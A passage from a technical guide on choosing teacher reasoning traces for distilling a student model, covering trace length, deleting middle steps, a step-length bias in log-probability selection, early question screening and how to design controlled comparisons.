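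For the medium question, the median is 5,600 tokens and the MAD is 800. The 2,200-token trace is more than three MADs below the median, which prompts a closer look and exposes the guess. The remaining candidates for the medium and hard questions are:

| Question | Length | Failed-step fraction | Tests its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5,000 | 0.30 | No |
| Medium | 5,600 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Medium | 6,400 | 0.15 | No |
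| Medium | 7,800 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Hard | 14,000 | 0.45 | No |
| Hard | 17,000 | 0.20 | Yes |

The procedure picks the 5,600-token and 17,000-token traces over shorter ones because each contains less abandoned work and includes a check.

| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global cutoff | Six traces | 2,200; 5,000; 5,600 | None | 23,300 |
| Shortest correct | 900 | 2,200 | 14,000 | 17,100 |
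| Full procedure | 900 | 5,600 | 17,000 | 23,500 |

The global cutoff and the full procedure give the student almost the same number of tokens. With the cutoff, 45% of those tokens come from the easy question and none from the hard one. With the full procedure, 4% come from the easy question and 72% from the hard one. This may also be too imbalanced, since the usual training loss is summed over tokens. A developer could offset the imbalance by including more questions of medium difficulty.

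The last two rules would differ less on real traces. Shorter traces for a question usually contain fewer abandoned attempts, so both rules will often pick the same trace.

### Keeping the beginning and the end

Even a well-chosen trace can contain text that the student doesn't need. In September 2026, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* proposed deleting the middle of each trace before training. The method splits a trace into steps at blank lines and keeps the first and last $n$ steps. With $n = 100$, a trace of 260 steps loses steps 101 to 160, and a trace of 150 steps loses nothing. Using $n = 100$ for s1's questions and $n = 200$ for a sample of 100,000 OpenThoughts examples removed about 20% of the tokens in each case.

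The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. The versions with only one end kept the same number of steps as the version with both ends.

| Student and data | Full trace | Beginning | End | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, s1 | 63.9% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
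| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

Keeping only the two ends of each trace beat keeping the full trace in every row, but by less than two points. Most of the 32B student's gain came from AIME, where it got four more answers right out of 90. It is therefore safer to conclude that cutting a fifth of the tokens from the middle of the traces does no harm than that it helps. Deleting steps at random lowered the 32B student's average to 70.9%, and having Claude compress the traces lowered it to 60.1%.

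It is less clear that the middle of a trace is redundant. Language models labelled a sample of steps from the s1 traces and classed 54% of the middle steps as deduction and 14% as backtracking. Planning was concentrated at the beginning and conclusions at the end. The researchers acknowledge that these labels don't show which steps are unnecessary. They propose that a capable student model can fill in a missing middle using what it has already learned. This fits their finding that students below a certain level of general ability gained nothing from training on only 1,000 s1 examples.

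Deleting the middle of a trace could also teach a student to jump to conclusions, and the study did not test for skipped work or faithfulness. This step therefore belongs at the end of the procedure, for long traces and capable students. A trace with few abandoned attempts probably has less to cut.

### A hidden preference for long steps

Some developers select traces to which the student model already assigns high probability, on the theory that familiar text is easier to learn from. They average the log probabilities of the tokens in each trace and keep the traces with the highest averages. Wang, Miao and colleagues showed in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (April 2026) that this rule favours traces with long steps.

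The cause is the first token of each step. A step can begin in many ways, so its first token tends to be improbable, and the tokens after it are easier to predict. In one example, the first token of an eight-token step has a log probability of −6.69, and the step averages −2.15. The first token of a 67-token step has a log probability of −5.48, but the step averages −0.41 because that token is averaged with 66 others.

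The effect on a whole trace follows from simple arithmetic. If $Z$ is the share of tokens that open a step, then

$$\text{average} = (1-Z) \times \text{average of other tokens} + Z \times \text{average of first tokens}$$

Suppose two traces are equally predictable, with the first token of each step averaging −1.0 and all other tokens averaging −0.3. One trace has 20-token steps and the other has 50-token steps.

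| Steps | $Z$ | Plain average | Without first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.05 | −0.335 | −0.300 |
| 50 tokens | 0.02 | −0.314 | −0.300 |

The plain average ranks the second trace higher only because it has fewer steps. Leaving out first tokens removes the difference, and this is the simpler of the two corrections that Wang and colleagues propose. It also discards whatever the first tokens reveal about the trace. Their other correction keeps those tokens and fits a regression across the dataset:

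$$\text{average} = \beta_1 \times \text{first} + \beta_2 \times \text{others} + \gamma Z$$

where "first" and "others" are the average log probabilities of the two kinds of token. The corrected score is the plain average minus $\gamma Z$. They estimated $\gamma$ at −0.68. With $\gamma = -0.7$, both traces in the table would score −0.300.

To test the corrections, they collected 20 responses to each of 800 maths problems, five from each of four teachers, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of the 16,000 responses.

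| Selection | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plain average | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Shortest responses | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Random | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest responses | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest average without first tokens | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Highest average after regression | 30.8% | 80.0% |

The plain average did much worse than random selection, partly because it drew too heavily on a single teacher whose steps were long. The corrections may therefore help partly by mixing the teachers more evenly. A more even mix can't explain the whole benefit, because random selection also mixed the teachers evenly and scored lower than either correction.

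The plain average also unintentionally filtered responses by length. Across the selection rules that Wang and colleagues examined, the chosen responses averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400. Anyone who selects by log probability should therefore compare step length and total length before and after selection. The rows for shortest and longest responses are weak evidence about length within a question, since those rules appear to rank all 16,000 responses together.

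### Choosing questions before writing full traces

Sampling eight long traces for every candidate question wastes compute if most of the questions will go unused. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes SFTProbe, a method that chooses the questions before sampling full traces. The teacher writes only the first 100 tokens of each trace, where it usually restates the problem. The method then slightly alters the student's weights and measures the altered student's loss in predicting those tokens, which is higher for harder problems.

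After the method drops the easy group, the teacher extends the remaining traces to 1,000 tokens. The method then groups questions whose traces produce similar losses across several altered copies of the student, and samples evenly from the groups for variety. The teacher writes full traces only after this sampling. An earlier version, *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), also used the first 100 and 1,000 tokens, but it had to start with a set of full traces.

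In mathematics, 5,000 examples chosen this way matched 89,000 from OpenThoughts with 53 times less computation, and 7,500 beat the 89,000 by 2.5%. Some of the advantage may come from the teacher, because Jin and colleagues used QwQ-32B, and Guha and colleagues had found that changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B raised scores by itself. SFTProbe doesn't choose among several traces for the same question, so it can replace the first step of the procedure but not the later ones.

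### Goal, student and later training

If the goal is accuracy, abandoned attempts should count for more than length, and a developer can keep several good traces per question. If the goal is to use fewer tokens, the shortest complete correct trace is a better choice. For the invented questions above, those traces are 900, 5,000 and 14,000 tokens long, 15% fewer tokens in total than the traces the full procedure selects.

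Token savings can be larger when easy questions get almost no reasoning. When Fan and colleagues cut each trace to the part that a conventional model needed, about 36% of the examples kept none of the trace and 38% kept all of it. After training on them, the 7B distilled R1 model used 35% fewer tokens on five maths tests with no loss of average accuracy. Qwen3-4B used 34% fewer, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 71.3% to 59.4%. On coding problems, the three distilled R1 models used 17% to 41% more tokens than before, so a saving in one subject may not carry over to another.

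For students of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, the evidence on trace length is conflicting. Sensible defaults are strict loop removal and a mixture of mostly short traces with a few long ones, like the mixture that helped Qwen2.5-3B. Whether the student can already reason probably matters as much as its size.

If reinforcement learning follows, the training set should keep varied approaches and real checks for that stage to build on. There is also less reason to select strictly for brevity, which made almost no difference to the final length in *Correct, Concise and Complete*. A developer can instead shorten outputs during reinforcement learning, when accuracy is constantly measured.

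### The comparison to run

A team can find out how trace length affects its own student model by training one copy on the shortest correct trace for each question, one on the longest and one on a random correct trace, using the same questions for all three. A fourth copy trained on the output of the full procedure is also useful. The team needs the random set to separate the effect of length from the effect of fine-tuning on correct answers.

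Every question needs at least three correct traces, or the sets will contain the same traces for the hardest questions. If the teacher solves a question 5% of the time, getting three correct traces takes about 60 attempts on average. Dropping such questions would save money but remove the cases where length may matter most.

The team should run the comparison twice, once with equal example counts and once with equal token counts. Suppose there are 2,000 questions, and the shortest, random and longest traces average 6,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. With equal example counts, each student trains on 2,000 traces once, for totals of 12, 16 and 24 million tokens. With equal token counts, all three train on 24 million, which takes two passes over the shortest set, one and a half over the random set and one over the longest. If the longest set wins only when example counts are equal, its extra tokens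 are the likely reason. Training on a trace again isn't the same as training on a new one, so a more careful version would add other short correct traces for the same questions instead of repeating the first.

Single runs won't be enough. If repeated runs of the same training differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two sets with $n$ runs each has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

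If $\sigma$ is one point, the standard error is 0.8 points with three runs per set and 0.5 with eight. The controlled experiments on length found differences of about 0.6 to 3.6 points, so three runs per set are enough to detect the largest differences but not the smallest.

Average accuracy alone would miss several of the ways in which brevity can do harm:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
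| Accuracy by difficulty | Group test questions by the student's success rate before training. Report single answers and majority votes, with a generous token limit. |
| Tokens used | Report averages for each difficulty group, and the share of responses that loop or reach the limit. |
| Skipped work | Use problems whose steps a program can verify, and tedious tasks such as counting errors or returning complete code. |
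| Faithfulness | Plant hints and count acknowledgements. Test whether traces help a reader predict answers to related questions, and report how consistent those answers are. |

The team should decide before training how much accuracy on hard questions it would give up for a given reduction in tokens. Suppose the student trained on the shortest traces matches the student trained on random traces on final answers but produces more invalid reasoning. Then the reduction has come partly from skipped work, and the next selection should put more weight on complete traces.
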